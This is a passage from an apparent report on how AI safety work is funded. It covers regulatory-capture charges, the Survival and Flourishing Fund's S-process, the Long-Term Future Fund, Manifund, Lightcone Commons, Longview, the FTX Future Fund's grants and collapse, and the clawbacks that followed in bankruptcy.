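### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them and use those rules against their competitors. The AI researcher Deborah Raji made a version of this charge to Politico, arguing that a licensing system would entrench the firms in Open Philanthropy's network because only a few large companies could cope with it.

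Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that large AI companies were influencing the administration "from the inside" for anti-competitive ends, and he named Dustin Moskovitz. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny used the 1970 act to bring Buchanan into the White House around the time Moskovitz was investing in Anthropic. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls.

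Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The documents support him on one point, because they show that Georgetown continued to pay his salary but the government reimbursed it every month, so CSET's donors did not bear the cost. His defense is also stronger because he was arguing for the importance of computing power in 2020, before Anthropic existed.

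In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its own favour, and of driving a wave of state laws that hurt start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had backed a California safety law that exempts businesses with annual revenue below $500 million.

That exemption fairly answers the complaint about start-ups, at least for that law. It would not answer Raji, because a licensing system without such an exemption could easily favour the largest companies, whatever its supporters intended. The charge applies less well to the chip controls, which protect American AI developers from Chinese competition but do little to favour a large American developer over a small one, and which reduce Nvidia's sales. People can also hold a belief sincerely and profit from it. Many who wanted AI rules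 had argued for them before they had any stake in an AI company, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, but their later investments gave critics a legitimate reason to ask about it.

### Money for elections

American law bars charities and private foundations from supporting candidates, so campaign money has to come from individuals, companies and political groups. Moskovitz promised $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Donald Trump. The pledge had nothing to do with AI, but it has not helped groups he funds look neutral to Republicans.

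AI companies and their investors have since become much larger political donors. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light regulation and began with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The donation was more than a third of what Open Philanthropy had promised CSET for its first five years.

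## Smaller funds and how they divide money

A grantmaker may need almost as long to investigate one researcher's six-month project as a new institute. Coefficient Giving is short of staff rather than money, so it has good reason to concentrate on large grants. Several smaller funds make small grants, often to individuals not backed by a charity or to projects too new to have a track record.

The smaller funds also try to decide faster, and they can back work that the dominant funder finds unpromising or awkward. Their independence may be useful in itself. EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, began to separate from Open Philanthropy in 2023. According to *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), EA Funds' managers hoped this would make small projects less reliant on a single funder and people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy.

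### From BERI to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

In 2017 Andrew Critch, a mathematician at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley, founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) to handle hiring and purchases for university groups. Jaan Tallinn, who had given to MIRI directly for years, began sending grants through BERI.

In 2019 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) took over organising Tallinn's grants, and BERI went back to mainly helping university groups. BERI still receives money on behalf of others. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists it as the receiving charity for three projects, including the Oxford China Policy Lab, with a combined total of about $1.2 million.

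Tallinn leaves the choice of most grants to evaluators. He recruits people who disagree with one another and gives each of them influence over part of the money, using a method that SFF calls the S-process, short for "simulation process".

### The S-process step by step

1. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant. The curve shows how much good the next dollar would do once the applicant already has a given amount. It normally slopes downwards, because applicants pay for their most valuable work first.
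2. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values letting each of them direct the next dollar. These curves determine the evaluators' simulated budgets.
3. The software lets the evaluators take turns. Each gives a small sum to the applicant whose next dollar that evaluator values most, allowing for what everyone has already given, until the budgets run out.
4. The evaluators look at the result, argue about it, and redraw their curves. The software then runs the simulation again.
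5. The funder makes any final adjustments and decides what to pay.

Suppose a funder has $300,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs $150,000. A laboratory, a summer school and a podcast have applied. The evaluators give $50,000 at a time. The invented numbers below show how much good each evaluator thinks a dollar would do.

| Evaluator and applicant | First $50,000 | Second $50,000 | Third $50,000 |
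|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: laboratory | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Ana: summer school | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ana: podcast | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: laboratory | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben: summer school | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben: podcast | 9 | 7 | 5 |

On their first two turns, Ana chooses the laboratory and Ben chooses the podcast. On the third, Ana values another $50,000 for the laboratory at 5 but the first $50,000 for the school at 6, so she switches to the school. Ben stays with the podcast. The laboratory ends up with $100,000, the school with $50,000 and the podcast with $150,000.

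If Ana then persuaded Ben that the podcast's third $50,000 was worth only 2, he would give that money to the school. If the funder instead trusted Ana twice as much as Ben, Ana would direct $200,000 and Ben $100,000, and the podcast's third $50,000 would go to the laboratory.

A committee that averaged the two evaluators' numbers would give each applicant $100,000. The podcast does better under the S-process because Ana's low opinion of it does not stop Ben from spending his share on it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intended this, and its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes a process that favours projects at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. This suits hits-based giving, but one evaluator's mistake can be enough to fund a bad project.

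The method also gives evaluators a reason to understate how much they value an applicant. Ben valued the laboratory's first $50,000 at 7 but paid none of it, because Ana did. An evaluator who expects others to support a popular applicant could rate it lower and save the money for applicants that only they favour. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been an SFF evaluator four times, accepts in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks the other evaluators would notice.

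### What the evaluators did in 2025

SFF used twelve evaluators in 2025, six in a main track and three each in tracks on fairness and freedom. They recommended $34.33 million in funding, well above the $10–20 million SFF had predicted. The three evaluators in the freedom track accounted for $13.99 million of this, although SFF had expected $2–4 million, while those in the fairness track accounted for only $1.8 million. Evaluators often supported applications from outside their own track, so these totals are better evidence of whose judgement Tallinn trusted than of how much he cared about freedom or fairness.

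SFF also added a simulated thirteenth evaluator, whose curves averaged everyone else's. Its recommendations show how much the method matters. It recommended $676,000 of the $919,000 total for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that many evaluators evidently liked, and nothing for MIRI. MIRI's total was still $1.607 million, because the freedom track recommended $1.561 million.

About $9.7 million of the recommendations were matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Applicants who accepted this condition scored better because each of Tallinn's dollars would bring in outside money. SFF hopes matching will make its grantees less dependent on Tallinn, though some outside donors would probably have given anyway.

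Applicants who cannot wait for a full round can ask for a "speculation grant". SFF gives chosen individuals budgets for these quick grants and later counts the money towards whatever the evaluators recommend. By the time of the 2025 announcement, recipients had already received $6.15 million of their recommended funding this way. A speculation grant is also the normal way into the full round. According to *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, over 95% of previously evaluated applications had received one. One person's quick decision can therefore matter a great deal to an applicant whom none of the chosen individuals knows.

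Even with this filter, the evaluators in 2026 had more than 200 applications. SFF expects each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on a round, which is about nine minutes per application if divided equally. Mowshowitz says he has always spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and that the process was clearly breaking down. He still thinks well of the process overall and found the applicants much better than in earlier years.

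### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) opened in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Anyone could donate to it or apply for a grant. A small committee rated the applications, and most of its members worked mainly on other things, such as research or running organisations.

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 16 months in which the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000. The fund accepted 37% of all applications, and half of those it did not immediately reject. The median applicant waited 29 days for an answer. One grant paid a researcher $23,544 to make 12 episodes of a podcast on AI risk, and another gave $316,000 to MATS, the training programme that Open Philanthropy also supported.

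The committee's public write-ups were unusually frank. Oliver Habryka, a committee member, wrote that he strongly disagreed with the research direction of Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher who had received $220,000 from the fund. He still considered this support among the fund's best recent grants, because Turner had produced more insight than Habryka had expected from that direction. Linchuan Zhang admitted being less sure than before about the value of a $200,000 grant to Manifold Markets, a forecasting site. The write-ups let readers see how the committee weighed evidence, but they did not cover every grant, because 52 grantees asked the fund to publish nothing about them.

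Monthly applications to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) rose from 35 in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023, while funding for long-term causes fell after the collapse of FTX. In July 2023 the fund had $992,871 in reserve, about one month's spending. It raised its standard for grants and put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of those that still met the new standard. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. As the two separated, Open Philanthropy offered to give the fund $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million.

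Payout reports later became rare, and in August 2026 the managers closed the fund. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), one of them explains that other funders now run large programmes for small grants and that the managers had more valuable things to do. Legal work was another reason. The fund depended on the Centre for Effective Altruism for its legal existence, and the grants that excited this manager most, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, often created the most risk for the Centre. Over time the manager had begun to choose grants partly by what the Centre could comfortably handle, so depending on a larger charity can make a small fund cautious too.

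EA Funds replaced LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a different team and received about $0.9 million of LTFF's remaining $3.7 million. The old managers kept control of the other $2.8 million and planned to distribute most of it through a new platform, Lightcone Commons. The new fund promises quarterly reports, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives its usual grant size as $10,000–150,000.

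### Manifund and Lightcone Commons

Austin Chen, one of the three founders of Manifold Markets, started Manifund in 2023. It relies on regranting, which the FTX Future Fund had tried in 2022. Each regrantor chooses grants alone, which lets Manifund send money within days. It publishes proposals and grants, so anyone can see who supported what. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000.

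Manifund also handles payments for other people's programmes. In 2026 it distributed the money for *grantmaking.ai*, a $1 million round with grants of $5,000–50,000 and decisions planned within 15 days of the application deadline. Regranting is faster than using a committee, but regrantors can make grants without anyone else's agreement. Publicity can expose a bad grant, though usually after the recipient has started spending the money.

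Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in 2026, opens the S-process to many funders at once. Donors can follow one or more evaluators, bring their own, or choose projects themselves. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) explains how two donors split the cost of a project they both like. If one would fund it up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their total budgets, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000.

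Habryka's rule addresses an old problem in charity, which is that donors have a reason to wait for one another. Unlike an early investor in a good company, who gets a larger share of it, an early donor to a good charity gets nothing extra, and later donors can keep their money for something else. Under the rule, donors can see how they would split the cost before they commit anything.

Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. That is small compared with what Moskovitz gives through Coefficient, but it lets evaluators whom Coefficient did not choose influence how some of his money is spent. Lightcone Commons charges 3% on top of each grant and pays evaluators another 2%. It plans a round every three months and has announced that it has decided the grants for the first.

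Habryka also dropped some of SFF's requirements. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, and applicants no longer need a speculation grant to be treated equally. Donors can still give trusted people budgets for urgent grants. If one of these people advances a project $10,000 and the next round funds it, the first $10,000 goes back into that person's budget, which rewards people who spot good projects early.

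### Longview Philanthropy and the sums involved

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded it in 2018. Its staff design a giving strategy for each donor, investigate projects and recommend grants, and the donor decides which grants to make. Longview also has its own funds, including one for AI and one for work on digital minds.

More than 2,000 people gave to its public Emerging Challenges Fund, which favored projects that could be explained to a wide audience and would benefit from having many donors. That fund is closing too. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says these were the two funds that had been receiving the money the organization's donors gave to reduce catastrophic risks. So donors with a few hundred dollars to give have lost two established options while services for the very rich are growing.

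| Fund | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | more than $60 million | about $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.9 million | $20–40 million |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet open | $15–25 million in the first round |
| Manifund | about $6 million | about $6 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | no published total | $3.7 million left at closure |

Longview's estimate of $350 million for 2026 is rough. Its running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and the estimate assumes the same pace for the rest of the year. SFF's total for 2025 includes matching pledges that recipients might never claim, and its 2026 range includes $6–12 million for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. About $2 million of LTFF's balance is also counted under Lightcone Commons. Even so, Longview alone could direct more money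 in a year than Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2024.

Separate funders may still be exposed to the same financial risks. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash could reduce funding from SFF, Lightcone Commons and Coefficient at the same time. One commenter suggested that money for AI safety might also matter much less in that case.

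### Evaluators who know the applicants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) deliberately relied on evaluators who did the same kind of work as its grantees. These evaluators can judge a technical plan quickly, but in a small field they have often worked with the applicant or competed with them for a job.

SFF's 2025 round shows how close the ties can be. Two of its main-track evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were the chief executive and president of MIRI. Almost all of MIRI's recommended funding came from the freedom track, where neither was an evaluator, so the published figures give little reason to think they steered money to their employer. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had helped develop the S-process software and was recommended for $1.3 million, mostly from the main track. Publishing the amounts by track lets outsiders notice such connections, though it does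 not show what the evaluators said to one another.

Asya Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund while working at Open Philanthropy, its largest funder. The chair of a sister fund at EA Funds also worked at Open Philanthropy. Because of this overlap, both agreed to step down as chairs, and EA Funds said it was unlikely to let an Open Philanthropy employee chair a fund again.

When LTFF's managers decided to spend money through Lightcone Commons, Habryka was on both sides of the arrangement. Lightcone waived its platform and evaluator fees, worth about $100,000 on a contribution of $2 million. A reader welcomed the waiver but replied that bias in choosing recipients mattered more, since many would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader was right that this was the larger problem, because personal ties could influence how the whole $2 million was distributed.

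No participant in Lightcone Commons can veto another's grants. This protects unpopular projects, but it also means that nobody can stop an evaluator from favouring a friend. Instead, every funder and evaluator on the platform can see evaluators' rankings by default, and funders can stop following anyone they distrust. But evaluators earn a 2% fee, or $20,000 for each $1 million that funders entrust to their judgement, which gives them a reason to tell funders what they want to hear.

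Three of SFF's twelve evaluators chose to stay anonymous in 2025. Habryka lets evaluators on Lightcone Commons use pseudonyms, but expects new funders to trust pseudonymous evaluators with less money. Anonymity can protect evaluators from applicants who would lobby them or resent a refusal, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whom the evaluators know.

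## The FTX Future Fund: how it gave and how it ended

The FTX Future Fund used the quick methods of the small funds but had a budget that could have exceeded Open Philanthropy's. It opened at the end of February 2022 and lasted less than nine months.

### From a lunch to a foundation

Sam Bankman-Fried had lunch with William MacAskill in about 2012, while he was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bankman-Fried wanted to work on animal welfare, but MacAskill suggested that he could do more good by earning to give, according to a New York Times article that Khaleej Times republished. Bankman-Fried became a trader, then founded the trading firm Alameda Research and FTX. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* put his wealth at $22.5 billion at age 29. He had given away $50 million the year before and planned to give $500 million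 the next year.

The FTX Foundation began with other causes. According to EA Forum's *FTX Foundation*, it started a climate programme in July 2021 and, that October, a fellowship in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters. The Future Fund was its programme for the long-term future, and Nick Beckstead, who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, was the fund's chief executive. His colleagues were MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and, later, Avital Balwit.

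Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried. Three colleagues, who made up the foundation's board, also contributed: Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, two senior engineers at FTX. The FTX Foundation had no endowment, unlike Good Ventures, which held money that Moskovitz and Tuna had already set aside for giving. Bankman-Fried told The New York Times in October 2022 that he did not have enough ready cash for an endowment, so his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing". A grantee waiting for a second instalment therefore depended on FTX still having money when the payment fell due.

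The FTX Future Fund said at its launch that it planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and could in principle spend up to $1 billion. Its main goal for the year was to test ways of giving that would still work with very large sums.

### Three ways to give

The fund's first progress report, *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), covers 262 grants and investments.

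| Channel | Grants and investments | Total | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60, worth $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15, worth $5 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 1, worth $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76, worth $20 million |

The regranting programme began with about 20 people and had more than 100 regrantors by April. Each had a budget between $100,000 and a few million dollars. The staff normally approved the grants that regrantors recommended unless they found a risk of harm, a conflict of interest or a bad effect on the effective altruism community. The staff usually answered within 72 hours. They paid regrantors based on the volume and quality of their grants, and partly on whether the fund later supported the projects they had started.

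The fund's speed sometimes decided the outcome. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and recommended a grant for him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down an offer from a law firm.

The fund's regranting programme was meant to spread decisions among a hundred people, but a small number of them had directed most of the money spent. Over half had made no grants. Regrantors had spent $31 million of the $100 million or more that the fund had set aside for them, and eleven grants of at least $500,000 made up $23 million of the $31 million.

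The open call gave anyone three weeks to apply. It drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 4%. First reviewers gave a fifth of the applications at least 6 out of 10, and the fund accepted 18% of that group. That works out to about 60 of the 69 grants, so an application that scored below 6 had almost no chance.

The staff had hoped to find technology founders from outside the movement to start new projects, but most of the applications they liked came from effective altruists or people already working on the same problems. One reader of the report replied that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to plan an organisation. Another followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter but heard about the fund only in mid-April, after the deadline. The result may therefore reflect the timetable more than a shortage of founders.

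The call also took about twice as much staff time as planned, and the fund had no plans to repeat it soon. Without another call, it was harder for strangers to get money, because the fund did not publish a list of regrantors they could approach. Commenters defended the secrecy, arguing that applicants would flatter or manipulate known regrantors, though one conceded that it could hide favouritism.

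Staff chose the other 25 grants, which took more than half the money. The two largest, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy and $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, together came to more than a fifth of everything the fund had given. MacAskill chaired the Centre's British board and Beckstead its American one, and Longview listed both men as advisers. Both organisations were obvious candidates for a funder with these aims, but the staff also expected that the best grants in this group would have found money elsewhere, in which case the fund added little.

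### How much went to AI

AI received more grants than any other subject but only about 15% of the money. Effective altruism received $34 million, and work on biological risk and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million. The average AI grant was about $260,000, while the average in biology was about $1 million. The money for biology included a $10 million investment in HelixNano, a start-up developing a COVID-19 vaccine. Many of the AI grants paid for one person's time. These included most of the more than 20 grants of $3,000–20,000 for students' summer research.

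Regrantors supplied about half of the AI money. They recommended $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of a language model, and up to $250,000 to repeat a survey of experts' views on when AI would outperform people. Through the open call, the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine won $1.5 million for alignment research.

Later counts are higher. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund gave $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, but warns that this may be too high if some grants were not paid. The extra months explain the difference from the June figure, since the fund was growing quickly and AI's share of its commitments seems to have stayed at about 15%.

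*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a much larger figure, a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations. Of this, $500 million was the investment in Anthropic, and only about $30 million was Future Fund money for AI safety.

### Bigger plans

The fund encouraged people to plan on a scale that few in the field had considered. On its application form, it asked how much a project could productively spend each year at its maximum size. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at once, but the staff had wanted projects that started small and could grow very large after showing results.

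The fund also offered to support fellowships, higher salaries and time away from teaching so that people could leave their current work. Leach's grant was for $175,000, enough to compete with a law firm's offer. Other grants for training or changing careers were as small as $1,450. The grants covered different lengths of time, so they are not a measure of how much pay rose across the field.

Several organisations started or grew quickly with the fund's help. The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting received $2 million to open, and Non-trivial Pursuits received $1 million to launch a careers programme for students. At least 20 researchers at leading universities received more than $100,000 each, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. In June the fund's staff were impressed by the founders' earlier careers but had seen too little of their new work to judge it.

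*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts the loss from the fund's collapse at several hundred million dollars a year relative to what people had expected. The fund had committed money at roughly that rate for only about six months. Much of the loss was therefore money not yet promised to anyone, but people had already changed jobs and started organisations expecting more to follow.

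### Warnings

Some universities had trouble finding out who was offering them money. An administrator at the University of California, Irvine, commented on the launch announcement that the university could not confirm the foundation's charitable status, as state tax law required. Staff at two other campuses asked for similar details. New foundations are often disorganised, so this was weak evidence of anything worse.

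Two organisations refused grants. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down $7.5 million after its trustees made their checks, as Kahn (2022) reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*. MITRE, an American research nonprofit, declined $485,000 for work on biological weapons. Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* calls the decisions prescient, but neither organisation would explain its reasons. They may have distrusted FTX or just disliked the terms. Sequoia Capital and a large Canadian pension fund both invested in FTX, though they had far more resources to investigate it.

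Effective altruists had already had trouble with another cryptocurrency donor. In October 2020, American prosecutors indicted Ben Delo, who had helped fund MIRI, over weak controls against money laundering at his exchange, BitMEX. He pleaded guilty in 2022 and received a presidential pardon in 2025. Kerry Vaughan, a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who had broken with the movement, wrote on Twitter that MacAskill stopped mentioning Delo as a likely donor after the indictment but kept praising Bankman-Fried.

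The most serious warnings were private. Many of Alameda's staff had left together in 2018 after falling out with Bankman-Fried. People described their earlier doubts only after the collapse, in comments under the resignation letter by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues. One former colleague remembered saying at the time that Bankman-Fried belonged in jail, but thought listeners had taken it as exaggeration. Another former employee disputed the harshest accounts of the split.

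A commenter from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had heard from many people that Bankman-Fried was unusually dishonest. Most of them seemed afraid he would retaliate, and they asked for confidentiality. Lightcone still took $2 million from the fund, partly because it reasoned that this left more of other donors' money for other projects. The people in this discussion were writing after FTX collapsed, and none of them claimed to have expected a fraud of this size. Readers who commented on the June report had asked for a list of regrantors and for details of how the fund would measure results, but none had asked whether FTX could keep supplying the money.

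### November 2022

FTX failed within ten days:

- 2 November: The news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda's assets consisted largely of FTT, a token that FTX itself had created.
- 6 November: The head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that it would sell its FTT. The price fell, and customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX.
- 8 November: FTX stopped paying withdrawals, and Binance provisionally agreed to buy it.
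- 9 November: Binance abandoned the purchase.
- 10 November: The Future Fund's team resigned.
- 11 November: FTX filed for bankruptcy.

FTX could not repay its customers because billions of dollars of their money had gone to Alameda. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

All five members of the team signed the resignation letter. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They expected many promised grants to go unpaid. They gave grantees an email address and offered to answer questions as private individuals.

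The collapse also ended a competition that the fund had opened seven weeks earlier. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's views about the future of AI. Beckstead later added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid, and advised entrants to save their work for a contest at Open Philanthropy, his former employer, which planned to divide $225,000 among six winners.

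### The $160 million

News reports often put the fund's giving at $160 million without making clear what the figure covered. Kahn wrote on 14 November that the fund had "awarded" this sum. The next day, in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022), he wrote that the fund had "pledged" it. A reader could easily take "pledged" to mean that the fund still owed the money.

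The fund itself reported that by 1 September 2022 its staff had committed more than $160 million and regrantors over $50 million more, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). Total commitments were therefore about $210 million. The $160 million included grants already paid as well as those still owed, but not the regrants.

The best available figure for the unpaid part is about $90 million, which Bloomberg got from an anonymous person familiar with the fund. Subtracting it from $210 million leaves about $120 million paid, if the fund committed little after 1 September. In October, the FTX Foundation gave a lower figure, saying that $90 million had gone through the Future Fund, and even that may have included future instalments. The foundation counted this $90 million as given, so it is separate from the unpaid $90 million that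 Bloomberg reported.

A reader added up the public grant lists for Smith (2022), in *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants*, and got $132.7 million, but the fund updated its website only quarterly and the list was out of date. Some of the grants had come from an FTX subsidiary that had since gone bankrupt, so even grantees who had received their money could face a clawback.

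## Repayments, lost funding and reputation after FTX

When FTX filed for bankruptcy, thousands of its customers had lost access to their money, and charities had already spent some of what FTX gave them. American law lets the managers of a bankrupt company's estate recover some of its earlier payments, even from recipients who did nothing wrong, and divide the money among the people the company owes.

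### How an estate recovers a gift

The estate can undo certain payments to creditors, called preferences, from the 90 days before the filing, or from the year before if the creditor was an insider with close ties to the company. The purpose is to treat creditors equally, since a failing company that pays one creditor in full leaves less for the rest. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Avoidance Powers*, the payment must have settled an existing debt while the company was insolvent and left the creditor better off than a liquidation would have. Courts presume the company was insolvent during those last 90 days.

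A simple gift does not pay off a debt, but if a donor has signed a binding promise to give in instalments, a late instalment may count as paying a debt.

The law on fraudulent transfers is a greater risk to charities. The U.S. Code's *Title 11* lets an estate recover payments a company made in the two years before its bankruptcy filing if the company meant to "hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. The estate can also recover them without proving intent if the company was insolvent and received less than reasonably equivalent value in return. Most gifts meet the condition about value, because the donor receives nothing it could sell to repay creditors. State law sometimes lets the estate recover older payments too.

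Congress protected some charitable gifts in 1998, but only those from "natural persons", and usually only up to 15% of the donor's gross income for the year. The protection does not cover gifts from companies or any gifts made with intent to defraud.

A recipient who acted in good faith can keep the money to the extent that the recipient gave the company value in return. Commenters on *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), a post by Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, debated whether charitable work counts as value. One doubted it, because pandemic research adds no money to a bankrupt company's accounts. Another suggested, cynically, that the value FTX received was a better reputation.

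The estate can also pursue people whom the first recipient paid. Under the bankruptcy code, as reproduced by FindLaw, they can keep the money if they gave something of value in return, acted in good faith and did not know that the original payment could be undone. The estate can collect each sum only once.

### An imagined grantee

Suppose that Alameda, the trading firm tied to FTX, supported a small charity that trains AI safety researchers. The charity spent everything on salaries, apart from a $20,000 gift to a student. FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, so the charity's position would be roughly this:

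| Payment | What could happen |
|---|---|
| $100,000 in October 2020 | Just outside the two-year period; safe unless state law reaches back further |
| $200,000 in March 2022 | Recoverable as a fraudulent transfer if Alameda was insolvent or intended fraud |
| $100,000 in September 2022 | Recoverable on the same grounds, and perhaps also as a preference if Alameda had signed a binding promise to pay it |
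| $100,000 promised for 2023 | Never arrives; the charity can join the other creditors and ask for a share |

The estate could demand $300,000 from a charity that had already spent it, because having spent the money is no defence. The charity's staff could keep their wages, since they had worked for them in good faith. A student who had given nothing in return for $20,000 would be more exposed to a claim, but a lawsuit would probably cost more than it recovered.

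In November 2022 grantees did not know how much money the FTX estate would try to recover. Open Philanthropy's counsel warned that the estate would probably ask for some or all of the money paid out since about 11 August. One reader had spoken to lawyers who thought preference claims very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Both could be right, because the estate could easily send demand letters for claims that might fail in court.

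### What the grantees repaid

Effective Ventures made the largest known repayment by an effective altruist group. Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and about ten other projects. The two charities paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

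The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) gives a much smaller figure, $4,246,503, because the commission regulates only the British charity. The American charity repaid the other $22.5 million. A commenter explained under a post by Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, that the estate gave up its claim to another $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. Most of that was more than four years old and would have been harder to recover.

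Effective Ventures assured donors that it would not use new gifts for the settlement. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. If so, Open Philanthropy ended up paying for work that FTX had appeared to fund.

The Alignment Research Center, a small research nonprofit, chose to return its entire $1.25 million grant. According to Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse*, the center reasoned that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, but the wiki's automated check did not find this statement in the cited source.

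FTX paid the Center for AI Safety at least $6.5 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). FTX's estate asked the centre to account for the payments, and the centre refused. After a phone call in August 2023 and emails in October failed to settle the matter, the estate asked the court for a subpoena, as PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) reports. The subpoena would compel the centre to hand over documents, but the request did not accuse it of wrongdoing.

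Lightcone had received about $4 million in 2022 and had spent or committed nearly all of it by the time FTX failed. Habryka says that Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000, a large part of its reserves, and that the estate rejected this without a counter-offer and sued. The estate also claimed a $1 million deposit that FTX had paid when Lightcone was buying a property. Lightcone said that it had never owned the deposit and that the money was still with the company handling the sale.

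Habryka had asked Open Philanthropy for money to return to FTX's creditors, but it declined. He had also ignored some of the estate's messages because every lawyer he interviewed advised him to wait, and he later thought this was a mistake. The two sides eventually settled.

Habryka argued that the law treats charities unfairly and that Congress should extend the 1998 exemption to gifts from companies and foundations. A commenter replied that Lightcone had got some charitable work out of the money, while the victims had got nothing. The commenter also pointed out that a generous exemption would encourage the owners of a failing company to give its money away before creditors could claim it. The second objection is stronger. The change also would not have helped Lightcone much, because the exemption does not apply when the donor intended fraud.

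The moral case for repayment looked weaker after February 2024, when the estate said it expected to return all customers' money, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Expects to Return All Customer Money; Clawbacks May Go Away*. But the estate valued customers' claims at the low cryptocurrency prices of November 2022, so many still missed out on large gains. The estate sued Lightcone later that year.

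Most small grantees never faced a lawsuit. The estate told the court that suing many of the people who had received money through Effective Ventures would cost more than it was worth. The U.S. Code normally gives an estate two years to sue, and *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that this period ended in November 2024. The estate could still pursue anyone it had already sued or who had agreed to extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand thought the law there might allow six years, but considered a claim unlikely. Another, now free to keep a small grant, gave it all to GiveWell's recommended charities and to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households.

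### Filling the gap

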